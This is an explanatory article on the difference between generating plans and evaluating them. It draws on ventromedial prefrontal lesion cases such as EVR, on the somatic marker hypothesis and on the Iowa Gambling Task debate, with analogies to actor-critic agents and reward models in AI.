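# Making plans and judging them: what brain-lesion studies show about agents whose evaluation fails

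## What does it mean to separate making plans from judging them?

Suppose a man wants to eat out tonight. He can name three restaurants nearby and correctly describe what each would be like, including the food, the bill, the walk home and how he would feel in the morning. An hour later he is still at home, because none of this has settled where to go. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes a real patient, known as EVR, who after brain damage could take hours over a restaurant and still not choose one.

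The man made plans but failed to judge them. Plan generation means producing possible courses of action and working out what each would lead to. Plan evaluation means assigning a value to those courses of action, or to the states they lead to, in order to choose between them. Neurologists and psychologists have studied people who seem to generate plans normally but evaluate them badly, mostly after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These cases are also relevant to artificial intelligence, because many AI agents produce options with one component and score them with another, and the scoring component is usually learned and imperfect. Whether the two jobs are really separable, in brains or in machines, is disputed.

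### A simple planning agent

The simplest planning agent proposes some options, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and chooses an option. If *s* is the present situation, *a* is a candidate plan, *f*(*s*, *a*) is the predicted outcome and *V* is the score, the agent chooses the *a* for which *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) is highest. Proposing and predicting make up plan generation, and scoring is plan evaluation. Choosing is a final step in which a rule, here taking the highest score, turns scores into an act. The choice of rule matters a good deal when the scores are poor.

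In practice, making plans and judging them overlap. When people choose a restaurant, the ones that come to mind are mostly ones they already like, so they have done some judging before they have a list. Machines can also judge options while generating them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes scoring models that cut off unpromising lines of reasoning while a language model is still producing them. In such a system, a bad evaluator worsens both the list of options and the choice among them.

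### Rewards, values and other scores

Several kinds of score are easy to confuse here. A reward scores what has happened. A value function estimates the total reward expected from a state or action onward.

Some invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Dinner at the Thai place gives the man 6 points of pleasure tonight and 2 more tomorrow, because he sleeps well. The bistro gives him 7 tonight, but he loses 1 tomorrow when he looks at the bill. The pizzeria gives him 9 tonight, but he loses 6 tomorrow after a night of heartburn. The pizzeria has the highest reward at the table, but the Thai place has the highest total, with 8 points against 6 for the bistro and 3 for the pizzeria. A good value function would estimate these totals before he left home.

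The general formula is

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …],

where the *r*'s are the rewards at successive moments, E is the average over what might happen, and *γ* (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The totals above use a discount of 1, so tomorrow counts in full.

Many learning agents have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates value. The critic guides the actor through an error, a measure of surprise computed after each step. The error is the reward just received plus the value of the new situation, minus the value expected beforehand. Suppose the man expected 8 from the Thai place, but the food is bad and dinner brings only 3, with the usual 2 still to come tomorrow. The error is 3 + 2 − 8 = −3, so the critic lowers its estimate for the Thai place and the actor becomes less likely to choose it again.

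This arrangement uses the critic during learning, so a trained actor can keep choosing sensibly with the critic switched off, at least until its environment changes. Other agents use their value estimates when they choose, as in the four steps above, so a broken evaluator harms their choices immediately.

A reward model is a separate model that people train, usually on human preferences, to score an AI system's outputs. In the standard design, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets it out, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns scores *r* such that the probability of a judge preferring answer *i* to answer *j* is

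*P*(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Add ten points to every answer and the formula predicts the same preferences.

A verifier judges whether a proposed answer or plan is correct. It may be an ordinary program, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) gives the example of a code compiler. It may also be a trained model, which can be wrong like any other. A verifier could establish that the pizzeria is open on Mondays, but a reward model or a value function would be needed to judge whether it is the better choice for dinner.

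Some models learn to predict, at each word of an answer, whether the answer will turn out correct, which is close to what a value function does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes the two by how they are trained. The correctness predictor learns from fixed labels of right or wrong, while a value function usually learns from the agent's own recent attempts, so its targets shift as the agent changes.

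### How an evaluator can fail

The man choosing among the three restaurants could plan perfectly, listing the right places and foreseeing every consequence, and still score the options wrongly.

| | Tonight | Tomorrow | True worth | Flat scores | Noisy scores, Monday | Noisy scores, Tuesday | Biased scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai place | 6 | +2 | 8 | 5.1 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Bistro | 7 | −1 | 6 | 5.0 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
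| Pizzeria | 9 | −6 | 3 | 4.9 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

A flat evaluator gives the options nearly equal scores, and how this affects the man's behavior depends on his rule for choosing. If he waits for one restaurant to lead by a full point, he never decides. If he chooses at random, with better odds for higher scores, his choice becomes nearly arbitrary. Under the preference formula above, extended to three options, he would choose the Thai place about 88% of the time with the true scores. With the flat scores, he would choose it 37% of the time, the bistro 33% and the pizzeria 30%. If he always takes the top score, however small the lead, he still chooses the Thai place every time, and nobody notices the fault.

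A noisy evaluator errs at random. On Monday the man picks the Thai place and on Tuesday the bistro, and each time his choice seems clearly better to him. If each score is typically off by about 2 points (a standard deviation of 2, in a bell curve), the bistro outscores the Thai place on roughly one evening in four. Averaging four independent judgements of each restaurant reduces this to about one evening in thirteen.

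It can be hard to tell from choices alone whether an evaluator is flat or noisy. Under the chance rule just described, halving every difference between the man's scores has exactly the same effect on how often he visits each restaurant as doubling the randomness in his choices. To find out which fault he has, an experimenter needs more evidence, such as his ratings of the restaurants. A man with flat scores rates all three about the same, while a man with noisy scores rates them far apart but differently on different days.

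A biased evaluator errs in a consistent direction. If the man adds 6 points to any restaurant with a queue outside, and only the pizzeria has one, it now scores 9 and he confidently goes there every night. Averaging his judgements doesn't help, because they all contain the same mistake. Better planning doesn't help either, because the more restaurants he thinks of, the more likely the list is to include a bad one with a queue, though there are mathematical limits on how much worse an error of a given size can make his choice.

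Short-sightedness is a bias of this kind. If the discount is zero, so that tomorrow counts for nothing, the scores become 6, 7 and 9, and the pizzeria comes first again. With these numbers, the Thai place comes first only if tomorrow counts for more than three-eighths as much as tonight. Calling the zero-discount ranking an error assumes that the man, on reflection, cares about tomorrow. If he doesn't, his preference is unusual but his evaluator is working correctly.

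An out-of-date evaluator is biased too. Suppose the cook leaves the Thai place and dinner there is now worth 2, but the man's score for it stays at 8. He will overrate it every night until the score changes. Psychologists test for this with reversal learning, in which people learn that one option is rewarded and the experimenter then switches the reward to another. The restaurant example also shows that it can be hard to tell from behavior whether prediction or evaluation is at fault, because the man goes to the same restaurant either way. If he has not heard about the cook, his prediction is wrong and his evaluation may be fine. If he can describe exactly how bad the food has become and goes anyway, his evaluation is at fault.

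### What a brain lesion can show

The evidence about people comes mainly from lesions, which are areas of localised brain damage, such as those left by a stroke or tumour. A brain scan can show that a region is active while people choose, but that activity might only accompany the choice. Fellows (2012) argues in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology* that lesion studies can establish that a region is necessary for a behaviour, whereas most other methods give only correlations.

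A lesion study is still not a true experiment, because strokes are not assigned at random. The review *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls the method "quasi-experimental", partly because patients may have had small unnoticed strokes or failing abilities before the lesion under study. Lesions also don't follow the boundaries that interest psychologists. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) point out in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that researchers cannot separate the functions of two regions that are always damaged together. Larger lesions are more likely to damage something important wherever they are. Some deficits come from a cut connection between distant regions rather than from damage to a single region.

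The vmPFC lies near the brain's midline, behind the lower forehead and above the eye sockets. Messimeris and colleagues define it as the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex (the surface above the eyes) plus the parts of the brain's inner wall below the front bend of the corpus callosum (the thick band of fibres joining the two hemispheres). But the anatomical review *Prefrontal connectomics* describes the area as "not well-defined anatomically" and lists several incompatible definitions. So two studies of "vmPFC patients" may concern rather different parts of the brain.

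If ten such patients choose badly, the reason might be tiredness, medication or general loss of tissue, which could affect anyone with brain damage. Careful studies therefore include control patients with damage elsewhere. *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* compared ten vmPFC patients with ten healthy people, who provided a normal baseline, and with ten patients whose damage spared the frontal lobes, who showed the effects of brain damage in general. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* made a closer comparison. All 23 of its patients had frontal damage, and a neurologist who did not know their results sorted them by whether the damage reached the ventromedial area. Only this second design can separate an effect of vmPFC damage from an effect of frontal damage in general.

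If a lesion impairs one ability and spares another, the result is a dissociation. A patient who lists restaurants and the consequences of choosing each one as well as anyone, yet chooses badly among them, would show a dissociation between plan generation and plan evaluation. But choosing may simply be harder than listing. Chater and Ganis (1991) give the example of injured people who can walk but not run. It would be silly to conclude that walking and running use separate equipment, since running uses the same legs and is more demanding.

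A double dissociation deals with that objection. It requires a second group of patients, with damage somewhere else, who show the reverse pattern. Chater and Ganis observe that there are presumably no people who can run but not walk, whereas some injuries impair throwing but not running and others do the opposite, because throwing depends on arms. For plans, the missing group would be patients who judge soundly among options that someone else lays out, but who cannot come up with the options or foresee their consequences.

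Even a double dissociation does not prove that there are two separate systems. Chater, in *How much can we learn from double dissociations?*, objects that the pattern can arise when the mechanisms behind two tasks overlap almost completely, as long as each task has one small part of its own. Damage to either part then produces half of the double dissociation. A double dissociation between planning and judging would therefore show that each needs something the other can do without, but not how much they share.

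All of this assumes that the tests measure what they are supposed to, and a low score on one task does not identify the process a patient has lost. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, describes a patient with epilepsy who does badly at learning lists of words. Poor attention, trouble finding words or low mood could produce the same score as poor memory, the obvious explanation, so the clinician has to test each of them separately. A bad choice can also have several causes. The man at the pizzeria may have forgotten his last visit, never pictured the morning after, or pictured it and given it no weight. The same problem affects the best-known test in this field, the Iowa Gambling Task, a game of 100 card choices in which the two decks with larger wins lose money overall. Patients with vmPFC damage often do badly at it, but Messimeris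 and colleagues note that other people do too.

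## What did patients who could reason but not choose well show?

The patient EVR, who could take hours to choose a restaurant, did more than anyone to persuade neurologists that a person might make plans well but judge them badly. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in 1985, and Damasio later wrote about him under the name Elliot. Loring and Meador (2006) recount in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* that he was a successful accountant of 35 when his personality began to change. The cause was a tumour above his nasal cavities, by then the size of a small orange, that was pressing both frontal lobes upward. Surgeons removed it along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. According to *A Modern Phineas Gage*, a chapter of Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994), the resulting lesion covered the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes, including the vmPFC, and on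 the right it also destroyed the white matter at the core of the lobe.

After the operation he did well on almost every test. Two years later his verbal IQ was 120 and his performance IQ, which depends more on visual puzzles, was 108, where the average is 100. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage stick to the old rule, but EVR completed all six stages in 70 sorts. He could also make sensible estimates from limited knowledge, the kind needed to guess how many giraffes live in New York City. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional and recommended psychotherapy, which didn't help.

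At work, meanwhile, he might start sorting a client's documents, then become absorbed in one and read it carefully all day. Or he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. According to a 1985 passage that Messimeris and colleagues quote, when choosing a restaurant he discussed each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, then drove to each to see how busy it was, but still could not choose. Yet he put all his savings into a home-building partnership with a former coworker whom the company had fired, even though his family and friends warned him against it. The business failed and he went bankrupt. His marriage ended, and so did a brief second one that his family and friends had opposed.

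Taking hours to choose a restaurant and losing one's savings are different failures. EVR could describe every restaurant, but none stood out enough to end the search. A flat evaluator would have that effect on someone who waits for a clear lead. But he put everything he had into the partnership against the advice of people close to him. Flat scores explain that only if something else decided the matter, such as an impulse or a persuasive partner. A biased evaluator explains it more directly, because it would have rated the partnership highly every time he thought about it. He may have had both faults, or one fault and different ways of choosing on different occasions. The anecdotes don't include his own ratings of the options, so we can't tell which.

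### Social problems on paper

If EVR had forgotten how people behave, or could no longer think of things to do, we could learn little about evaluation from his bad choices. Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy*, checked for both problems by giving him five kinds of task about imaginary social situations. Four of the tasks were spoken tests, which Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) describe in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*.

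In the Optional Thinking Test, the examiner describes a small conflict, such as two people wanting to watch different television channels, and keeps prompting for solutions. The score is the number of distinct, relevant solutions. In the Awareness of Consequences Test, the person completes a story about a character facing a temptation, such as keeping an accidental overpayment in a business deal. They tell what the character thinks before acting and what happens afterwards, and scorers count how often they mention the likely consequences. In the Means-Ends Problem Solving Procedure, the person is given a goal, such as meeting people in a new neighbourhood, and the score is the number of effective steps they propose for reaching it.

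The fourth spoken test is a moral dilemma in which a man can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug. The examiner asks whether he should do it and why, and grades the maturity of the reasoning. In the remaining task, Cartoon Predictions, the person looks at a picture of characters in a social situation and picks which of three panels shows what would happen next. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) notes that EVR scored in the normal range.

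EVR passed the other four as well. Linquist and Bartol's *Two Myths About Somatic Markers* summarises his results across the 1985 and 1991 studies as normal or above average. But Damasio recalls that at the end of one session, after producing plenty of workable options, EVR said he still wouldn't know what to do.

These results are the strongest direct evidence that plan generation can survive when choice fails. The television problem requires proposing options, the money and cartoon problems require predicting outcomes, and the neighbourhood problem requires working out the steps to a goal. The stolen drug problem requires deciding whether the theft is right, which is already a kind of evaluation, and EVR could do that too. Loring and Meador report that an examiner told him about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the patient had been forced into cannibalism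 to stay alive. EVR answered that a psychiatrist's duty was to treat the man's mental ills and not to judge whether he deserved treatment. So he could still say what somebody else ought to do, but he had difficulty reaching decisions of his own.

Eslinger and Damasio had already suggested a reason for the gap, in a passage that Linquist and Bartol quote. An examiner puts the facts of a problem into words and presents them together. In ordinary life the facts arrive at different times and through different senses, and a person has to notice that they add up to a problem. If so, EVR planned well once somebody had set the problem up for him. That could explain why he entered the partnership, if he never connected the man's reputation, the man's dismissal and the warnings. It doesn't explain his trouble choosing restaurants, because he had collected those facts himself and had more than he could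 use.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio came to think the problem was in EVR's emotions. EVR described the ruin of his life calmly, like a spectator, and Damasio felt he suffered more listening to the story than EVR did telling it.

Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, looked for the same thing in the body. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly in response to something arousing. Patients with vmPFC damage responded normally to a loud noise, so their sweat glands worked, but they responded abnormally to socially meaningful stimuli. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that the patients' responses to emotionally charged pictures were weaker than those of healthy people and of patients with damage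 elsewhere, so brain damage in general can't explain the result. Nor can a failure to understand the pictures, if SuperSummary's study guide to Damasio's book is right that the patients could describe them in detail and knew which emotions would be appropriate. Looking at pictures doesn't involve making a choice, however. Damasio and colleagues connected the weaker reaction to bad decisions by proposing that people normally re-experience something of past rewards and punishments when they consider where an option might lead, and that these patients do not.

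Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, sets out this idea in more detail. A somatic marker is a bodily feeling, or the brain's simulation of one, that marks an option as good or bad. Suppose the man choosing between restaurants has already had one night of heartburn after eating at the pizzeria. On Damasio's theory, this is what happens the next time he wants to eat out:

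1. His vmPFC already holds a link between that kind of dinner and the bodily state that came with it. The link is only a way of bringing the feeling back. The facts about the dinner are stored elsewhere.
2. He thinks of the pizzeria and remembers what eating there leads to. At almost the same moment, the link activates brain structures that produce emotion, such as the amygdala.
3. His stomach turns, and his brain registers the change. Alternatively, the brain areas that sense the body take on the same pattern without any change in the body itself. Damasio calls this the "as if" loop and suspects that people use it more often than the real one.
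4. The unpleasant feeling occurs together with the thought of the pizzeria and marks it as bad. He may notice this as an alarm, or it may sway him without his noticing.
5. He drops the pizzeria before he has weighed its costs and benefits, and reasons only about the places that are left.

If the man can think of ten restaurants and five consequences of each, he has fifty pairs to consider. If markers remove seven restaurants straight away, he has fifteen. Damasio writes that without markers the options become "virtually equalized" and the person has to work through all the pairs by logic. In *Descartes' Error* he calls EVR's decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat", which describes a flat evaluator.

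On this theory, markers score plans and also shorten the list of plans to consider, and Damasio proposes that they boost attention and working memory. Losing markers should therefore also harm plan generation, but EVR's scores show no such harm, at least on problems that other people had written for him.

The theory's predictions about behaviour are less clear. Damasio expects people without markers to be slow and prone to error, but he also calls random and impulsive choice "a related pattern". Linquist and Bartol object that this conflates speed and accuracy. They count at least 38 versions of the hypothesis, which differ in whether markers are necessary or merely useful, whether they make decisions faster or better, and at which stage of a decision they act. A flat evaluator can produce either pattern, depending on the rule for choosing, so the hypothesis makes a definite prediction about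 a patient only when combined with such a rule.

Linquist and Bartol also doubt that markers help people generate, weigh or compare options. They think markers are more likely to alert a person that a decision is due, or to move the person to carry one out. In their example, a girl chases a ball into the road and her mother scolds her. The next time the ball rolls away, the sight of the road alarms her and she stops to think, but the alarm plays no part in her reasoning. This view fits EVR's test results, because he reasoned well whenever an examiner asked him a question, but it doesn't fit his trouble choosing a restaurant. He knew he had to decide and cared enough to drive to every restaurant, but he got stuck when he had to prefer one to another.

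### Damage in adulthood and damage in infancy

EVR had a working vmPFC until he was 35. Anderson and colleagues studied two young adults who had been injured in infancy. One, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a man of 23, had had a frontal tumour removed at three months. Both came from stable homes with well-adapted siblings, and both had normal intelligence, memory and language.

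Neither patient could keep a job or form realistic plans for the future. The woman stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and showed no remorse. The man ran up large debts, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them. The same research group had seen more than 25 patients whose brain damage occurred in adulthood. Those patients generally did not steal or attack anyone, and their behavior hurt mainly themselves.

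The two patients also did badly on the spoken tests that EVR had passed. They thought of few ways to resolve a conflict and gave little thought to the social and emotional effects of a decision. They reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, a stage typical of ten-year-olds. Both had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires moving discs between pegs in the right order, so their difficulties extended beyond social matters.

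Anderson and colleagues suggest that these two never acquired the social knowledge that EVR kept. Children learn much of this knowledge through reward and punishment, and by the age of three the woman barely responded to punishment. If so, the effect of losing an evaluator depends on when the loss happens. The same is true of an artificial agent with an actor and a critic. A trained actor can keep working for a while after the critic is switched off, but an untrained one has no signal to learn from.

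Two patients are not enough to establish this, and neither had exactly the same lesion as EVR. The woman's lesion included the front tip of the frontal lobes as well as the vmPFC, and the man's was only on the right side. But the comparison makes it risky to conclude from EVR's scores that social knowledge and evaluation are independent. After his operation, he may have kept knowledge that he could never have acquired without the tissue he lost.

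### How much the cases can support

The most famous case, that of Phineas Gage, is rather weak evidence, partly because nobody ever gave him a test that could separate making plans from judging them. Gage was an American railway foreman who survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron rod through his head. For the next twenty years, as Loring and Meador recount, most medical writers who mentioned him cited a Harvard doctor, Henry Bigelow, who had declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Then in 1868 Gage's own doctor, John Harlow, published a very different description. He wrote that Gage had become profane, obstinate and changeable, and kept devising plans that he abandoned as soon as he had arranged them. That sounds like EVR, but the psychologist Malcolm Macmillan later pointed out that Gage had spent years driving stagecoaches in Chile, a job that takes reliability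 and forethought, and argued that he had largely recovered. *Late recovery from acquired sociopathy in a boy with a left frontopolar injury*, by de Oliveira-Souza, Moll and colleagues, describes a similar modern case, in which the patient gradually became less antisocial and more responsible, starting nine years after his accident.

EVR's doctors gave him such tests, but he is only one patient, and on the right side his lesion extended well beyond the vmPFC. He was also more intelligent than most people, so he may have passed tests that another patient with the same damage would fail. Later group studies give some reason to think so. Schneider and Koenigs review several in which vmPFC patients came up with fewer workable solutions than healthy people, including for awkward social situations. In other studies they review, vmPFC patients had trouble imagining the future. Schneider and Koenigs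 conclude that these patients have difficulty both generating options and choosing among them.

Another weakness of the spoken tests was that nothing depended on the answers. *The role of social cognition in decision making* raises this problem about moral dilemmas and gives an example. When asked whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save several others, vmPFC patients are more likely than other people to say yes, which looks like weak emotion. But they are also more likely to reject an unfair share of real money, even though they then get nothing, which looks like strong emotion. Patients' answers about imaginary cases are evidently a poor guide to how they act in real ones.

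Their spoken moral judgements are not always normal either. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, vmPFC patients answer most dilemmas as other people do but are more willing to accept seriously injuring one person with their own hands to save several. The stolen-drug dilemma involves no such injury, so it would not have revealed this in EVR.

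EVR may have had another problem that his tests did not detect. *Deficits in Social Knowledge* compared 20 vmPFC patients, nine patients with frontal damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people on four tests of understanding social situations. Three tests used drawings or cartoons, and one used the meaning of phrases. Out of a possible 37 points, healthy people averaged 24.6 and patients with vmPFC damage on both sides averaged 17.8. The vmPFC patients were worse at matching faces and gestures that express the same feeling, and at choosing the missing panel in a story about people. They were not reliably worse at Cartoon Predictions, which EVR had taken, but he had taken neither of the two tests they found hard. The patients with frontal damage elsewhere did not score significantly below healthy people, but that group was small and the study did not compare the two patient groups directly, so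 it is uncertain whether the problem is specific to vmPFC damage.

Someone who misreads faces can choose badly even if his evaluation is sound, because he starts from the wrong facts about the people involved. EVR might have misjudged his business partner in this way, but he didn't have to rely on the man's face, since his family and friends had told him not to go ahead.

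## What does the Iowa Gambling Task show, and why is it disputed?

EVR passed nearly every test his doctors gave him, so Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed a card game to make his difficulties show up in the laboratory. Unlike the spoken tests, the game has stakes, though only in play money.

The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and turns over cards one at a time from four decks. Every card wins the player some money, and some cards also carry a penalty. The examiner explains that some decks are worse than others and that the player may switch decks at any time, but does not mention that the game ends after 100 cards.

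| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalty | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, averaging $250 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, averaging $50 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | $250 | +$250 |

A player who draws ten cards from deck A wins 10 × $100 = $1,000 and loses $1,250. On average, each card from A or B costs the player $25, and each card from C or D earns $25. Someone who took all 100 cards from the bad decks would lose $2,500, more than the loan, and someone who chose at random would roughly break even.

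The two bad decks lose the same amount in different ways. Deck A carries a penalty on about every second card. Deck B pays $100 on nine cards out of ten and takes $1,250 on the other. Its first penalty comes after nine winning cards, so a player who starts with deck B is $900 ahead by then. Decks C and D differ from each other in the same way, with smaller sums.

The examiner lays out the four decks, so the player doesn't have to think of any options. But he has to learn what wins and losses to expect from each deck, so a bad choice could come from a wrong prediction or from faulty evaluation. Much of the dispute over the task has therefore been about what players know.

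### The Iowa experiments

The first experiment, in 1994, compared six patients whose damage included the vmPFC with 44 healthy people. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that the healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients still preferred A and B at the end. EVR played several times and never learned, although healthy people improved when they played again.

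Such patients might be drawn too strongly to large wins, be untroubled by penalties, or ignore future consequences, whether good or bad. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes how the Iowa group tried to tell these explanations apart with a reversed game, in which every card brought an immediate penalty and some also brought a reward. The good decks had larger penalties than the bad ones, but their rewards more than made up for them. A person drawn to large wins or untroubled by penalties should have done well at this version, but the patients did badly again. The group settled on the third explanation, which they called "myopia for the future".

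The name is a little misleading. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, point out that each penalty arrives with the card that causes it. A choice at card 20 does not cause a penalty at card 60. Even someone who cared only about the next card (a discount factor of zero) would do well once he had learned that a card from deck B loses $25 on average and a card from deck D gains $25. The task is difficult because the player has to combine many past results, including some rare and large ones, into a single estimate.

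In 1996 Damasio's group measured skin conductance during the game in seven patients and at least a dozen healthy people. Both patients and healthy players reacted after they won or lost. The healthy players eventually began to react in the seconds before they chose as well, and more strongly when they were about to take a card from deck A or B. The patients never developed this anticipatory response. Damasio's group interpreted it as a somatic marker, warning the healthy players away from the bad decks.

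Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, then tried to find out whether the warning came before any conscious knowledge. Ten healthy people and six patients played. The examiner stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked the player to tell everything he knew about what was going on and how he felt about the game. From the answers the researchers divided the game into four stages:

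1. Before the first penalty, the player has nothing to go on.
2. In the "pre-hunch" stage, which began at about card 10, he has met penalties but has no idea how the game works.
3. In the "hunch" stage, from about card 50, he suspects that A and B are riskier.
4. In the "conceptual" stage, from about card 80, he can explain which decks are bad and why.

In the second stage, the healthy players seemed to start avoiding the bad decks and sweating before they chose from them. Three of the ten played well without ever reaching the fourth stage. Three of the six patients reached it but kept choosing badly and did not sweat beforehand. Bechara and his colleagues concluded that an unconscious bias guides healthy people before they know what they are doing, and that without it knowledge "may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior".

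Damage to the amygdala also impairs play, so the group wanted to know whether the two areas do the same job. *Different contributions of the human amygdala* (1999) reports a simpler experiment in which patients saw images paired with an unpleasantly loud sound. Patients with vmPFC damage learned to sweat at the images, and patients with amygdala damage did not. On Damasio's theory, the amygdala is needed to form a bodily reaction like this, and the vmPFC to bring it back when a person merely thinks about an option. But another difference between the tasks could also explain the result, because the images signalled only an unpleasant noise, whereas each deck gives a mixture of wins and losses that the player has to add up.

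### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland suspected that the healthy players in 1997 had known more than they volunteered. A person who has to tell all he knows nine times in one game may forget something, or leave out a suspicion he isn't sure of. So they gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, named the one they would keep if they could have only one, and estimated what a card from each deck brought on average. They also said how much each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a penalty, and how large the average penalty was. Maia and McClelland combined these last three answers into an expected result for each deck:

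expected result = win − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty.

A player who had understood deck B would answer $100, one and $1,250, which gives 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average results for that player so far. They did this because the order of the cards puts decks A and B ahead early in the game, so a player who prefers deck B after nine straight wins is making sensible use of the evidence he has.

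At every pause, beginning at card 20, most of the students given the questionnaire rated one of their two best decks highest, and most could give figures that supported the rating. Hardly anyone chose well without this knowledge. The exceptions were a few choices early in the game and some by a student who seemed to be picking cards at random. At three of the pauses, another student's figures did not support her choices, but her verbal explanations did. The students identified the good decks more reliably than they chose them.

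If the detailed questions had taught the students how the game worked, those students should have played better than the ones asked the original questions. They took only slightly more cards from C and D, about 64 against 59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) describes an experiment by Persaud and colleagues in which players bet on each of their choices. Players asked detailed questions began to bet wisely earlier than those asked general ones, but they did not begin to choose the good decks any earlier. Detailed questions may therefore help people notice something sooner without improving their play.

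In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues accepted the new findings but denied that they damaged the theory. They argued that the emotional signal matters, whether or not it is conscious. Some of their patients, who lacked this signal, had worked out which decks were bad but still chose them. They also asked their critics why, if healthy people sweat before a bad choice simply because they know it is bad, the patients who knew this didn't sweat too.

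Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer. The lesion might cut both the route from knowledge to action and the route from knowledge to the sweat glands. A patient would then choose badly and fail to sweat, without either problem causing the other. In their rejoinder, they also offered a reason why healthy players sometimes choose against their own judgement. A player who is unsure about the decks ought to try the worse-looking ones now and then, in case he is wrong about them. They also applied the Iowa group's own standard, which was knowing that C and D were the good decks, and found that at least 80% of students met it by card 50 on every measure. The hunch stage had begun at about that point in 1997, and the differences that the Iowa group reported before that stage were too small to be statistically reliable.

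Neither laboratory had recorded skin responses and asked detailed questions in the same experiment. Fernie and Tunney did both, with 32 students who played for real money. They estimated that most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Before that point, players did not reliably prefer the good decks. Their anticipatory skin responses did not distinguish good decks from bad ones either before or after it, so the experiment failed to reproduce the basic finding of 1996 and cannot show whether the responses or the knowledge comes first. The figure of 40 cards also depends on a strict standard, which counts players as knowing enough only if they never later seem to forget. By a looser standard, the students who were asked detailed questions knew enough by card 22.

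Fernie and Tunney also found that, except for deck A, players' estimates of what a deck paid had no reliable relation to what they had actually received from it. Most players could say that C and D were better than A and B, but not by how much. Knowing the ranking is enough to win the game, since a player can always take the top-ranked deck.

Another approach is to interfere with conscious knowledge and see whether play suffers. Hinson and colleagues asked healthy people to hold a string of digits in mind while playing a harder version of the game. Dunn and colleagues report that these people played worse and developed anticipatory responses more slowly, which suggests that both good play and anticipatory responses depend on deliberate thought. However, Turnbull and Evans found that patients with amnesia, who have great difficulty remembering recent events, can learn to prefer the good decks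 as long as the game has no long delays. Some learning in this task apparently doesn't need conscious memory, even if healthy people normally have such memories to draw on.

Maia and McClelland's experiment removes one argument for unconscious markers, because good play no longer shows that people choose well before they know anything. But it does not prove that the students' knowledge guided their choices. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that the students might have chosen on some other basis and consulted their knowledge only when asked.

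The patients who knew which decks were bad are more informative about planning and judging than the students. Because these patients knew, bad predictions cannot explain their choices, so something must have gone wrong at a later step. But a patient who calls deck B bad has already judged it, at least in words. He seems to make one judgement that he can state and another that determines which deck he picks from, and only the second has failed. EVR showed a similar split between judging other people's dilemmas and making his own decisions.

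This conclusion rests on three patients in the 1997 experiment. If they reached the conceptual stage as late as the healthy players did, the researchers could watch them choose against their knowledge for only about 20 cards. Healthy students also sometimes choose against their knowledge, so a fair test would compare patients with healthy people who had answered the same detailed questions, but Maia and McClelland tested no patients.

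### Whether the body guides the choice

If bodily feelings steer people away from bad decks, people whose brains receive few signals from their bodies should play badly. Dunn and colleagues review several attempts to test this. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control functions such as sweating and heart rate, played better than a healthy comparison group. People whose spinal cords had been cut at the neck played about as well as anyone else. The main evidence for the theory was that 20 people with damaged peripheral nerves did slightly worse than healthy people, but the Iowa group had published this result only in conference abstracts.

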